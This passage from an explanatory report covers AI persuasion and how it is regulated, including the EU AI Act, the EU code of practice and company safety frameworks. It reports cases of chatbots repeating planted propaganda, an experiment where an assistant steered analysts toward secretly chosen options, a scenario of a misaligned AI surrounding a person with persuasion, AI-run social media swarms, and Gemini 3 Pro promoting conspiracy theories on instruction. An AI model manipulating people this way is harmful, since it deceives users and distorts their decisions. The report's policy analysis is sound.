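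The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After they and Reddit protested, the researchers decided not to publish, so the draft never passed peer review. Its result does not separate the effect of good arguments from that of a credible but invented life story, which a misuser would also exploit. The result also does not contradict Simon, because everyone who posts on this forum has already asked for counter-arguments.

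### People who already listen to an AI

The strongest reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that many people now start the conversation themselves by asking chatbots about candidates. Campaigns try to influence the answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a Colorado candidate for a transport board who found that chatbots gave uncertain answers about whether the office existed. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that chatbots would have information about the race.

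Propagandists can feed false stories to chatbots that people already consult, without needing a persuasive model of their own. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, Vinci cites the monitoring organisation NewsGuard, which found that a Russia-backed network called Portal Kombat published 3.6 million stories in 2024 and that chatbots regularly repeated its propaganda.

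In an Anthropic experiment, fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, a programming assistant, to evaluate a fictional farm advice scheme. They made four decisions about the method, each between two defensible options, and the researchers had secretly tossed a coin to decide which one the assistant would favour. The analysts chose the assistant's option 86 per cent of the time. They changed their minds in 60 per cent of cases when it opposed a view they already held, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

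The researchers had deliberately strengthened the assistant's preferences and told it not to distort data, so the study does not show that analysts would accept a false claim as readily. The assistant also had less influence on the final recommendation, where the analysts could consult their own results. But it already had the analysts' attention, because they needed it for their work. Exploiting this kind of trust would usually require control over a popular assistant or what it reads, and few misusers have that control.

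Future systems might reach people in more ways. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could target a person's allies and most of the information that person sees, and that the person might be unable to avoid it. SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You'll Never See Coming Is Already Talking to You* (2026) summarises a policy paper in *Science* about swarms of AI-controlled social media accounts. A swarm could post many versions of a message and amplify those that changed the most minds. This would be best-of-n selection with the public as the evaluator. Nobody had fully built such a swarm when the paper appeared.

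### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

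The ban covers a system whose effect is to distort behaviour, even if nobody intended it. It could therefore apply to a sales chatbot trained to increase purchases, even if the company never asked it to deceive anyone. But the ban applies to selling, supplying or using a system, so training a model to be persuasive does not break it. Because of the harm condition, a chatbot that convinced someone that aircraft spread chemtrails would probably also fall outside the ban unless the belief led to a harmful decision. According to the act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

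The act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Once the duties for that category apply, providers of these systems will have to manage risks and arrange human oversight, whether or not anyone can prove harm. This provision comes closest of any in the act to regulating a chatbot optimised to change votes.

American campaigns have fewer constraints. CBS News reports that most states do not require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI. Some vendors restrict their chatbots to material the campaign has approved. This should reduce invented claims, but the chatbots can still mislead voters by presenting only selected facts.

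### Rules for the companies that build the models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce. The other three are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code's definition of manipulation includes distorting beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions conversations over several turns. The code therefore covers a model's ability to persuade before anyone has suffered harm.

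The chapter's main limitation is that it covers only the most powerful models. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to select replies from two Llama models. The larger is above this threshold, and the smaller, which fits on a laptop, is far below it. Meta, which makes both, declined to sign the code in 2025.

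OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, originally listed persuasion among the capabilities the company tracked before releasing a model. The April 2025 version removed persuasion from the list. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk has to be severe and new in kind, and its harm has to be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI wrote that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

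Evidence from elections gives this choice some support, since it suggests that persuasion takes effect slowly and that people can often correct it. But these measures mostly govern what users do with a model, so they give OpenAI less reason to test how persuasive a model has become before releasing it. They also cannot stop someone from taking the same project to another company's model or an open one.

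Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Because it depends on what a model can do, it would cover persuasive ability that Google produced by accident, for example by training on users' approval. It does not require a model to refuse every request to mislead. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released two months later, promoted conspiracy theories in 88 per cent of Costello and colleagues' conversations when told to.

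Neither company's policy binds a person who optimises another developer's open model. Article 5 applies if that person deploys the result in the EU and the other conditions are met, but the authorities would have to find out who was running the model before they could enforce it.
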